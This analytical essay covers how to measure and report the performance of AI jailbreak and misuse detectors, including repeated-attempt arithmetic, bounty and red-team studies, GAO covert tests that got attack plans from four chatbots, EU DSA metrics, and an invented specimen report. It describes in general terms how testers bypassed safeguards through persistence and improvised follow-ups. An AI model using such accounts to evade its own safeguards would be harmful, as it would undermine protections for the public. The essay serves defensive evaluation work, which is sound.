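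The scale grades jailbreaks and not individual requests, but an evaluator could use its levels to weight misses. The draft makes each level "several times more serious than the last", and the exact multiple matters. Suppose one detector misses 40 jailbreaks at CJS-1 and another misses two at CJS-4. Counting a CJS-1 miss as 1, the first detector scores 40 whatever the multiple is:

| Each level is worse than the last by a factor of | Two misses at CJS-4 |
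|---|---|
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 54 |
| 5 | 250 |

The second detector is better with a factor of 2, and the first is better with a factor of 3 or more. A company would have to choose the factor before using the scale to compare detectors.

Adding the axes is also questionable. A jailbreak that gives an attacker an extraordinary new ability but is narrow, laborious and secret can get the same total as one that is moderate on every axis. Expected harm is closer to the product of the damage and the chance that someone causes it. Assessors can partly correct for this by raising the severity level for a single very dangerous output, but they can never lower a level.

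According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline provided little or no capability gain, so it would presumably have rated CJS-0 or slightly higher. Governments may hesitate to adopt a scale that gives such a low rating to an incident that alarmed one of them, especially when the company involved helped write the scale. Still, the scale would have given both sides a specific question to argue about, namely whether other models could do the same.

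The draft's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner detects it. An evaluator who labels a test set by severity therefore has to date the labels and revise them, since the harm from a miss can fall to nothing while the detector and the request stay the same.

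## Attackers who adapt to the detector

Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can change a blocked request and try again, and may need only one attempt to work. The formulas for expected cost leave this out because they treat recall as fixed. A detector that stops 99.9% of the attacks in a test set could delay such a person for an afternoon or for months. The score doesn't show which, because it is an average over a fixed list of attacks, usually written by people who couldn't see how this detector would respond.

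### Repeated attempts

The formula for false flags in a long session also applies to an attacker's repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Attempts | Detector blocks 99% | Detector blocks 99.9% | Detector blocks 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
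| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Three detectors score within one percentage point of each other on a test set. But an attacker needs 100 attempts on average to get past the first, 1,000 to get past the second and 10,000 to get past the third.

This arithmetic assumes that success is a matter of luck. If it depends on the request, the method or the person, the same 0.1% average can mean something quite different:

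| What decides success | Chance that an attacker with one goal succeeds within 1,000 tries | After the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, at 0.1% per try | 63% | The next request is as hard as the first |
| The request: one in 1,000 always gets through, the rest never do | 0.1% | The same request keeps working, but others don't |
| The method: one in 1,000 works on every request | 63%, with a new method each time | Every later request succeeds |
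| The person: one attacker in 100 succeeds on 10% of tries, the rest never do | 1% | That attacker keeps succeeding on one try in ten |

In the second row, attackers gain nothing by continuing to try, and an operator could reasonably be satisfied with the detector. In the third, once an attacker finds a way past the detector, it no longer provides protection, and that attacker can share the method with others.

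If attackers learn nothing from their failures and 0.1% of tries succeed on average, their average chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries is at most 63%. Any variation between requests or attackers lowers that chance, because some tries are wasted on requests, or by attackers, with little hope of success. Attackers who learn from their failures can exceed this limit. Suppose an attacker's first try has a 0.01% chance of success, and they learn enough from each block to raise the next try's chance by 0.01 percentage points. Their chance of succeeding within 100 tries is 40%, compared with 1% for an attacker who learns nothing.

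*Proprietary Problems*, a report from Cisco, which sells AI security products, compares single harmful prompts with conversations in which the attacker keeps adjusting. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with single prompts and 11.16% of the time in conversations. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. The two models had similar single-prompt rates, but attacks in conversations succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5.

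By the formula, those increases are what an attacker would get from about five independent tries against Opus 4.5 and ten against GPT-5.4. But all three of Amazon's Nova models in the study were harder to attack in conversations than with single prompts, so a conversation isn't just a series of independent tries. The tests measured the models' answers, so they don't isolate the effect of a separate detector.

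### Measures of an attacker's effort

Evaluators usually measure effort by *red-teaming*, which means having people or programs try to defeat a safeguard. The most natural result to report is the time or money spent before the first success, but this depends on whose time is counted. Suppose ten testers have up to 100 hours each. Two succeed, after 20 and 60 hours, and the other eight use all their time without success. The successful testers took 40 hours on average, but all ten together spent 880 hours, or 440 per success. An operator worried about one talented attacker would look at the 40-hour figure, while one wondering how soon somebody in a crowd will get through would look at the 440-hour figure. Neither figure applies to the next person to use a successful method, who may be able to copy it in minutes.

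Counting discoveries per thousand attempts lets evaluators compare campaigns of different sizes, but the amount of work in an attempt varies. A tester who sends 100 trivial variations of every idea will have roughly a hundredth of the discovery rate of a tester who sends each idea once, even if both find the same things.

Both measures leave out *breadth*, or how much a bypass unlocks. The title of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), for example, indicates how quickly somebody succeeded, but not whether the technique worked on one request or on most of them. Researchers call a jailbreak *universal* if it works on most harmful requests in a domain. Breadth matters because a harmful project usually has many steps. If a novice needs correct help with eight steps and a jailbreak provides it 80% of the time, all eight come out right only 17% of the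 time. An expert may need help with only one step, so a test that rewards only universal jailbreaks can overlook a narrow one that is dangerous in expert hands.

The last measure is how useful the output is, because getting past a safeguard can make a model's answers much worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered the multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Guessing among the four options gets 25%, so the first attack left about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second left about half. An evaluator who counted both as successful bypasses would miss that difference.

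It is harder to measure how useful an answer would be for real misuse, because few people can safely check whether instructions for a weapon would work. Researchers often have a language model grade answers against a *rubric*, a list of details that a full answer would contain. A high-scoring answer can still contain a mistake that makes the project fail, and a low-scoring one can supply the one fact an expert lacked.

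### Two studies of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) protected a chatbot with two trained classifiers. One read the prompt, and the other scored the answer as the model wrote it and could cut the answer off at any point. They then invited 405 people to attack the system through HackerOne, a company that runs *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

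In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of testing, no tester got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unprotected model's answer, nobody got more than six. Six detailed answers is still a lot of harmful information, so testers can extract some even when none of them finds a universal jailbreak. The 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate from usage logs, which has a central figure of 4,720 hours and ranges up to about 7,400.

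One report at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in how they had deployed the classifiers and did not count it. Excluding it was fair in a test of the classifiers alone, but an attacker can exploit either kind of flaw, so an operator needs to know about both.

People attacked a prototype that refused many harmless requests. For everyday use, the researchers trained a different version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it hadn't been trained on, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more compute. Citing the 3,000 hours of attacks alongside the 0.38-point increase therefore combines one system's robustness with another's false alarms.

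The successor study, published in January 2026, is the source of the exchange classifier and the probe-based cascade described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues again used paid testers, this time with eight questions, to test four designs. The researchers counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

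| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Discoveries per thousand attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design, which uses far less computation than the others. The discovery rate fell by 73% between the first row and the last. The study reports that refusals on real traffic fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is from the 2025 system. The design with a discovery rate of 0.0187 refused 0.073% of traffic, so the improvement over that design was much smaller.

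The fall in the discovery rate is also less certain than it looks, because the last row contains only one discovery. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, the last would account for at most one of their 14 discoveries about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer designs had 8 discoveries in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction a little under 5% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably harder to break, but the study has too few discoveries to rank them.

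The conditions also changed during the study. For the last two designs, Cunningham and colleagues replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for narrow attacks and showed testers the old questions with their grading rubrics. Some of these changes probably helped testers. Another let them make attempts without using up credits, so they had less reason to be careful. With the final design, testers made about 114 attempts an hour, which suggests that many were automated or minor variations. More such attempts would lower the discovery rate even if the detector were no stronger.

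Measures of time give different results. The one tester who broke the final design needed 30 hours, while all the testers together spent 1,736 hours per discovery. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade had the same number of discoveries per thousand attempts, but successful attacks on the cascade took less time on average.

In the same study, the researchers also tested a probe on its own against a fixed set of some 7,000 attempts by earlier testers. It failed to stop about 1.4% of them, a rate thousands of times higher than the rate of discoveries against the final design. The two rates measure different things. The researchers filtered refusals out of the fixed set and counted each harmful answer that got through, while a discovery required one method to work on at least six questions. The 1.4% figure is useful for comparing versions of a detector quickly, but an operator can't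 divide one by it to work out how many tries a real attacker needs.

### What "none found" means

In 198,000 attempts on the final design, testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the usual detail. Testers found four in 695,000 attempts on the older pair of classifiers. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up none about a third of the time, so finding none is weak evidence by itself that the final design is better.

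If 198,000 independent attempts all failed, the rule of three would put the true success rate below about 0.015 per thousand. But one person's attempts are closely related, so it is safer to count people. If none of 50 testers succeeds, up to about 60 in 1,000 similar attackers might still succeed with the same amount of time. The calculation does not cover attackers who are more skilled than the testers.

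None of the participants in the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade found a jailbreak that got answers to all the questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. According to a footnote in the study, expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was accurate, but a reader who saw only that result might have concluded that no universal jailbreak existed.

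### Hours from different testers

Anthropic reported a similar pair of results when it launched Claude Fable 5. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. But Anthropic also said that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one "within a brief initial testing window". Anthropic did not say that AISI had succeeded, and the other outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak on long agent tasks. Even so, AISI's short test may be more informative than the bounty.

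Suppose a typical bounty participant would find a universal jailbreak once every 10,000 hours of work on average, and a specialist team once every 50. A thousand hours of work by bounty participants would have a 10% chance of finding one, and 40 hours by the specialist team would have a 55% chance. Adding these up as 1,040 hours of testing would be meaningless, since nearly all the evidence comes from the specialists' 40 hours.

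How the total testing hours are divided among people also matters. If a bypass takes someone 30 hours of continuous work, as the one against the final cascade did, ten people with 100 hours each have time to find it, but a thousand people with one hour each do not. Testers also differ in their tools, knowledge of the safeguard and expected reward. Someone who has already broken three similar systems starts with knowledge that a newcomer may need weeks to acquire.

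Anthropic's announcement also reports a fixed test, in which an outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message cyber requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But this perfect score on known techniques did not reveal the model's vulnerability to the Amazon researchers' new one, which led to Fable 5's withdrawal three days after launch.

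AISI's tests avoid part of this problem because its own specialists attack model after model, which makes the hours more comparable. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two models released six months apart and reports that the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies gives the change as ten minutes to seven hours.

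That is a large improvement, but it applies to one pair of models and one kind of harm. Davies also reports that biological misuse took five hours in a case where other harmful content took ten minutes. The average, about two and a half hours, is far from both times. The report says that effort rose only for certain models and categories, and that the Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. When the Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its experts needed about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards. More capable models are not reliably harder to break. In Davies' data, capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

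The few hours of expert work that an attack takes can also change over time. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does the searching, the attacker may spend more on computation while human hours stay low, so money becomes a better measure of the attack's difficulty than hours.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks would cost. In July, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower bound, so the true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million. Even $15,000 would deter most individuals,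 but would hardly deter a criminal group that expects a large ransom. Attackers can also choose among models, so the lowest cost is what matters for any task that all four can do.

Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Blocking an attempt therefore does more than stop one request, because it also gives the operator a chance to act against the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the operator closes an account after 20 blocked attempts. The attacker then has about a 2% chance of success per account and needs about 50 accounts on average. If the operator never acts on blocked attempts, the attacker needs only one account. One operator could therefore be much harder to attack than another, even if both have the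 same detector and the same recall.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

Paid testers generally work with the developer's consent. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes tests done without it. In spring 2026, GAO staff covertly tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two to one involving the electrical grid.

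The safeguards on all four chatbots responded by refusing requests, removing content or suspending accounts. GAO's staff got around them all using what they call common techniques, and took less than 12 hours to get a plan from each chatbot. GAO then used experts, research and visits to confirm that the information was sufficient to carry out an attack.

In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a consultant's account of the report, Brinsa (2026) writes that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried prepared prompts from government, nonprofit and academic sources, which failed on all four chatbots. They succeeded only when they improvised in response to the answers. An evaluation limited to the prepared prompts would have recorded a 100% block rate for every chatbot, while one that counted completed projects would have recorded 0%.

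OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its current policy, a success rate of 99.1%. If each response independently had the same chance of failing, a project with 325 responses would include at least one failure 95% of the time. The failures probably weren't independent, and OpenAI and GAO applied different standards. GAO asked whether the whole conversation had produced a workable plan, which can happen even when nearly every response looks acceptable on its own.

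The tests also show the limits of taking action against accounts. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account after the testing had ended. By then GAO already had a plan, though the suspension might prevent it from getting another.

GAO ran one test per chatbot, so its results can't establish how often such attempts succeed or which company's safeguards are strongest. It also didn't disclose which company was which. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's studies, because the investigators finished before Fable 5 launched and neither scenario falls in the domain that Constitutional Classifiers cover. GAO also says that the information wasn't new, and that the chatbots helped by combining it into a plan in hours, which might otherwise take weeks or months. This helps an attacker, but less than access to secret knowledge would.

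### Whether worst-case tests exaggerate the risk

An operator could object that hardly any users behave like these testers. Most people who ask a chatbot for something harmful probably give up after a refusal or two. They don't have 30 hours to spare, a chance at a $35,000 reward or a copy of the grading rubric. A test built around the most determined attacker might lead an operator to block many harmless users to stop a threat it will rarely face.

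This is partly right, and the two kinds of measure answer different questions. Suppose 10,000 casual misusers make one attempt each and ten persistent ones make 1,000 each, with success a matter of luck:

| | Casual misusers who succeed, of 10,000 | Persistent misusers who succeed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector blocks 99% | 100 | 10 |
| Detector blocks 99.9% | 10 | 6 |

The better detector prevents 90% of the casual successes but only about 40% of the persistent ones. If both groups do the same damage per success, casual misusers cause more of the harm at first, and average recall is a good guide to the benefit of improving the detector. Insults and petty scams roughly fit this case. If each persistent misuser does 1,000 times as much damage, those ten people cause nearly all the harm, and an operator that looked only at average recall would greatly overestimate how much the better detector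 had reduced it. The gravest misuse, such as weapons development, is closer to the second case because it takes sustained work that a casual user is unlikely to do.

Worst-case tests can also overstate protection, even when excellent testers find no weaknesses. A state or a criminal group may have more time, money and expertise than any bounty attracts, and may keep its findings secret.

The division between casual and persistent misusers also stops holding once a method spreads. If one of the ten persistent attackers finds a universal jailbreak and publishes it, the 10,000 casual misusers no longer need skill or patience. Suppose 100 of them succeed with it each day. An operator that blocks the jailbreak after a day allows 100 additional successful misuses, and one that takes a month allows about 3,000, although both had the same recall on the day before publication.

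## What a deployment report should state

A detector's recall doesn't measure how quickly its operator blocks a newly published jailbreak. Several laws and proposals already call for reporting more than recall, but each covers only part of what an operator, a customer or a regulator needs to know.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The broadest legal reporting duty comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Since February 2024, platforms have had to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation at least once a year, according to the European Commission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the spreadsheet in which they must report accuracy, precision and recall for each moderation system, such as a classifier. Platforms with more than 45 million EU users must also break these figures down by official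 EU language and report every six months.

The spreadsheet divides moderation actions into categories of harm, such as cyber violence and the protection of minors, but it doesn't require accuracy or recall for each category. A platform that uses one classifier for every kind of harm can therefore report a single recall figure, even if the classifier performs poorly on one of them. Some of the other requirements go beyond what AI companies usually publish. Platforms must estimate users' exposure to violating content, for example as a share of all views, and explain any change that affects how they calculate their figures.

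The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for eight large platforms. The last column of the table below isn't in the reports, but it follows from the other three figures if they all describe the same set of cases. Write π for the share of cases that break the rules, P for precision and R for recall. Misses are π(1 − R) of all cases, false alarms are πR(1/P − 1), and the two add up to everything the system got wrong. So

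π = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − R) + R(1/P − 1)]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of cases that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
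| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |

The platforms seem to have measured very different things. Almost nothing in Facebook's data broke the rules, while almost everything in TikTok's did, so the accuracy column doesn't show that Facebook's system is better. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its system misses nearly half of the violations.

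YouTube's accuracy on user content is 98.92%. If 1.08% of the cases broke the rules, a system that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy. YouTube's classifiers may find more than the recall of 0.15% suggests. The template asks about content that a platform removes automatically, so if the classifiers mostly send videos to human reviewers, those detections might not count. A reader can't tell from these figures whether this explains the low recall.

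TikTok's 93.8% recall probably isn't recall in the usual sense either. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said that its automated systems acted on that same share of "all violating content" without human review. If that phrase means the violations that TikTok found, the figure measures how much of its enforcement TikTok has automated, and violations that nobody found would not lower it.

Snapchat reported a precision of 94%, a recall of 95% and an accuracy of 84%, but these figures can't all describe the same cases. With that precision and recall, accuracy must be at least about 90%, even if the data contain no correctly ignored harmless cases. Snapchat may have averaged each figure over several classifiers or countries, which can produce combinations that no single system could have. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every report before publication, mainly for formatting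 errors, and such software could easily also check whether the figures are compatible.

The breakdown by language is also patchy. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, LinkedIn 22 and X seven. (The study is inconsistent on LinkedIn, which it elsewhere lists as reporting by country.) Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. Country is a poor substitute for language in a multilingual country like Belgium, but the explanation at least makes clear that Snapchat's figures aren't by language.

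Appeals also provide evidence about false alarms. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems since the DSA took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. This reversal rate can be consistent with precision above 95% because people are more likely to appeal when a decision is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 removals are mistakes. If users appeal 20 of those 30 and 47 of the 970 correct removals, about 30% of appeals succeed even though precision is 97%. The reversal rate would be more useful alongside the share of all decisions that users appeal.

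Platforms also have to log each moderation decision in a public database, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that the new format allows consistency checks between the two sources. Trujillo and colleagues made those checks and found large discrepancies. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database has about 170,000. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions that followed a notice of illegal content, but the database has over 1.7 million. The researchers can't say which source is right, or whether the platforms counted differently. Either way, a legal duty to publish three standard metrics has not yet produced figures that readers can compare.

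### Proposals for AI models

The rules for AI models ask for fewer numbers and more argument. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describe five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that keep dangerous users out altogether and those that maintain protection over time.
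3. Gather evidence, for example from red-teaming and fixed test sets, with third parties either collecting or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

A deployment report should first state what the detector is meant to achieve, which most metrics leave out. Without that, no one can judge whether a recall of 95% is good enough. However, the Institute's example of a requirement is that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to" carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model, and no detector with a recall below 100% can meet that literally. A developer could test a narrower version, such as that a person with a computing degree and 100 hours should not get a working exploit for an unpatched system. The Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example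 of how such evidence could support a decision, in the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, works in a similar way for the models with the gravest risks. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. The code lists filtering inputs and outputs as one example. Developers send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks and safeguards, and publish a summary where the public needs one to assess or reduce those risks. The code doesn't set a minimum recall or a maximum false-positive rate. This is sensible because the right values depend so much on the use, but it leaves each developer free to choose its own metrics.

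Some researchers have asked for more specific reporting, such as ROC curves plotted on logarithmic axes, as privacy researchers plot them, and recall at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. For a probe that Anthropic researchers built to find hidden behaviour in a model, recall at those rates was 26%, 89% and 97%. The probe would look excellent to someone who could tolerate false alarms on one in 20 benign inputs, but rather poor if the limit were one in 1,000.

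Abbasi and colleagues end their study of hijacked agents with seven recommendations for evaluating detectors:

1. Report AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold, for a range of stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%, with intervals. Add an average of precision over all thresholds, calculated for the same attack rates.
2. State the mix of harmless cases behind every precision figure, and report false-positive rates for each kind of harmless case and recall for each kind of attack.
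3. Report how many of the agent's tool calls use tools that the detector saw in training, and include a test in which many tools are new.
4. Set thresholds without using the test data and show how they behave on every test set. If the agent may acquire new tools, hide some tool names during training.
5. Include a simple text-based detector for comparison, and try changing features that the attacker controls, such as the length of a tool's output.
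6. When testing on a second benchmark, also train and test the same kind of detector within that benchmark, and state how the labels treat unsuccessful attacks.
7. Test ready-made monitors in the same way, using their own decision rules.

The remark about unsuccessful attacks in the sixth item matters because an evaluator could honestly report different scores for the same detector, depending on whether the harmless cases include those attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues added 4,987 unsuccessful attacks to the harmless cases in AgentDojo, the combined detector's AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.63.

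Their experiments also suggest an eighth item, how the evaluator counted cases without a verdict. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to judge material on that benchmark 174 times, and the monitor treats a refusal as a flag by default. Leaving the refusals out lowers the false-positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, which means about ten fewer false alarms per 1,000 sessions at a 2% attack rate.

### Two system cards

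AI companies describe their detectors mainly in *system cards*, the documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 are strong on different items.

OpenAI's card usefully reports separate recall figures for biology and cybersecurity and, within biology, for prompts and generated text. An operator would also need the false-positive rate at the same threshold to work out how many harmless users the system would interrupt. They would need the number of test cases to put an interval around the 80.6% recall in cybersecurity.

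Anthropic's card gives more information about false alarms because it compares the new classifiers with the old ones on defensive work. But the classifiers saturate its recall test, so OpenAI's percentages are much more useful to a customer deciding whether to trust the looser safeguards.

Each company has published something that the other could copy. Neither set of figures meets the first recommendation of Abbasi and colleagues, because neither a recall of 80.6% nor a saturated test gives the share of alarms that would be real at any stated prevalence. The companies may have good reasons not to publish their own estimates of prevalence, which would show how much misuse they think they have, but they could instead report precision at several hypothetical prevalences.

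### What each item is for

A long report isn't necessarily a useful one. The test for including an item is whether somebody would decide differently after reading it:

| Item | Decision it informs | Who already asks for something like it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by harm category, with intervals | Whether to rely on the detector for a particular harm | Abbasi and colleagues, by kind of attack |
| Precision over a range of prevalences | Whether a flag can trigger automatic action or needs a person to check it | Abbasi and colleagues |
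| Threshold, and the date someone set it | Whether an operator can copy the setting or must recalibrate | Abbasi and colleagues, except for the date |
| Unit of counting and source of labels | Whether the figures are comparable with another company's | The DSA, as a description of methods |
| Cost assumptions | Where to set the threshold | Nobody explicitly |
| Attackers' effort and access | Whether to release a model, and what other protection it needs | The AI Security Institute and the EU code |
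| Alarms per day and reviewers' capacity | How many reviewers to hire, or how many alarms to allow | The DSA, but only for numbers of staff |
| Changes since the last version | Whether to upgrade, and which tests to repeat | The DSA and the AI Security Institute |

The most surprising omission is how bad the developer considers a missed case of misuse relative to a wrongly blocked user, since every threshold implies some ratio between the two. A developer may not want to write down that it considers one missed cyberattack as bad as 500 blocked programmers. But a customer running a coding service would choose a different ratio from one running a chatbot for schools, and neither can adjust the developer's ratio without knowing it.

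A deployment report should state what changed since the last version, not just give a new date. Snap published its DSA report for the second half of 2025 in February 2026 and reissued it as *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on 1 April, with the original still listed. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* logs corrections going back years. According to one entry, YouTube had failed to record some comment removals in early 2019, so Google revised the total. A researcher who compared that quarter with the next without seeing the log might have mistaken the correction for a change in moderation. A detector's log should also record when the policy or the test cases changed.

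### A specimen report for an invented detector

Lantern is a hypothetical misuse detector, and all its figures here are invented. It screens a chatbot's million daily conversations and sends the ones it flags to reviewers, who can read 1,000 a day. The operator must decide whether to replace version 3 with version 4. On a balanced test of 2,000 misuse conversations and 2,000 harmless ones, F1 rises from 0.90 to 0.96, so version 4 is clearly better by the headline score.

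The rest of the report might look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Lantern (invented) | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, and date set | 0.71, 4 May 2026 | 0.64, 2 November 2026 |
| Recall, fraud (1,200 cases) | 80% (78–82%) | 95% (94–96%) |
| Recall, malware (600 cases) | 85% (82–88%) | 92% (90–94%) |
| Recall, biological weapons (200 cases) | 94% (90–97%) | 81% (75–86%) |
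| False-positive rate on 100,000 recent conversations | 0.05% (0.04–0.07%) | 0.30% (0.27–0.34%) |
| Recall at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% | 85%, 92%, 96% | 78%, 97%, 99% |
| Precision if 0.01% of conversations are misuse | 14% | 3% |
| Precision if 0.05% are misuse | 45% | 14% |
| Precision if 0.1% are misuse | 62% | 24% |
| Alarms per day if 0.05% are misuse | 908 | 3,468 |
| Methods that worked on most harmful tasks, found in 240 hours of red-teaming | One, after 31 hours | Two, after 11 and 26 hours |

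A few notes would go with it:

- *Unit and labels*: Each case is a whole conversation. Two reviewers label it by the operator's written policy, and a third settles disagreements.
- *Mix of misuse*: The figures for precision, alarms and recall at fixed false-positive rates assume that 70% of real misuse is fraud, 29% is malware and 1% concerns biological weapons.
- *Costs*: The operator treats a missed case of fraud or malware as being as bad as 20 false alarms, and a missed biological case as being as bad as 5,000.
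- *Attackers' access*: Six outside testers had 40 hours each per version. They could make unlimited attempts without losing their accounts, but they couldn't see the detector's scores.
- *Changes*: The developer trained version 4 on many new examples of fraud. The policy and the test cases are the same as for version 3.

This operator's reviewers would find less misuse with version 4 than with version 3. If 0.05% of conversations are misuse, there are 500 cases a day. Version 3 catches 408 of them and raises few enough alarms for the reviewers to read every one. Version 4 catches 470 but also raises about 3,000 false alarms, so reviewers who read 1,000 alarms at random would find only about 135 cases.

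Starting with version 4's highest scores would help reviewers a lot, but they would still find fewer real cases than with version 3. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, version 4 still produces about 1,390 alarms a day and catches 78% of the misuse, or 390 cases. The top 1,000 alarms therefore contain at most 390 real cases. The same limit applies to raising the threshold.

The headline score did not reflect this, because both versions flagged 20 of the 2,000 harmless test conversations. In this invented example, version 4 often flags long coding sessions, which make up much of the real traffic but were rare in the test. F1 also did not show that recall on biological weapons had fallen from 94% to 81%, because only a tenth of the misuse cases involved them.

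Another operator could reasonably reach a different decision from the same report. Suppose it blocks every flagged conversation automatically, so reviewers' time doesn't matter. With the stated error weights, version 3's errors are as bad as about 3,800 false alarms a day and version 4's are as bad as about 8,300. But version 4 is better if missing a case of fraud or malware is worse than about 92 false alarms, which a payments company might well believe. The category figures also suggest running version 3 for biology and version 4 for fraud, an option the two F1 scores alone don't show.

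The extra work is modest in this example, although invented figures can't show how often a headline score is misleading. To measure both false-positive rates, reviewers would read every conversation that either version flagged in the sample of 100,000. That is about 440 conversations at most, or less than half a day's work at their usual pace. The red-teaming would cost much more, and a small company might have to rely on its supplier's results.

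### How much to disclose

Publishing detailed results could help attackers, but breakdowns by technique or language are much riskier than breakdowns by harm category. Attackers can freely choose a technique or language that the detector handles poorly, whereas the harm they intend determines the category. A person who wants help with a biological weapon gains little from learning that the detector is weaker on fraud.

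Suppose exactly one of 20 known jailbreak techniques gets past a detector. An attacker who tries them in random order needs 10.5 attempts on average, while one who has a table of the detector's recall on each technique needs only one. If the operator ignores blocked attempts, the table saves the attacker a few minutes. If the operator closes an account after five blocked attempts, the table also saves the attacker from losing an average of 1.5 accounts. Keeping the table secret is therefore more valuable to an operator that acts on blocked attempts.

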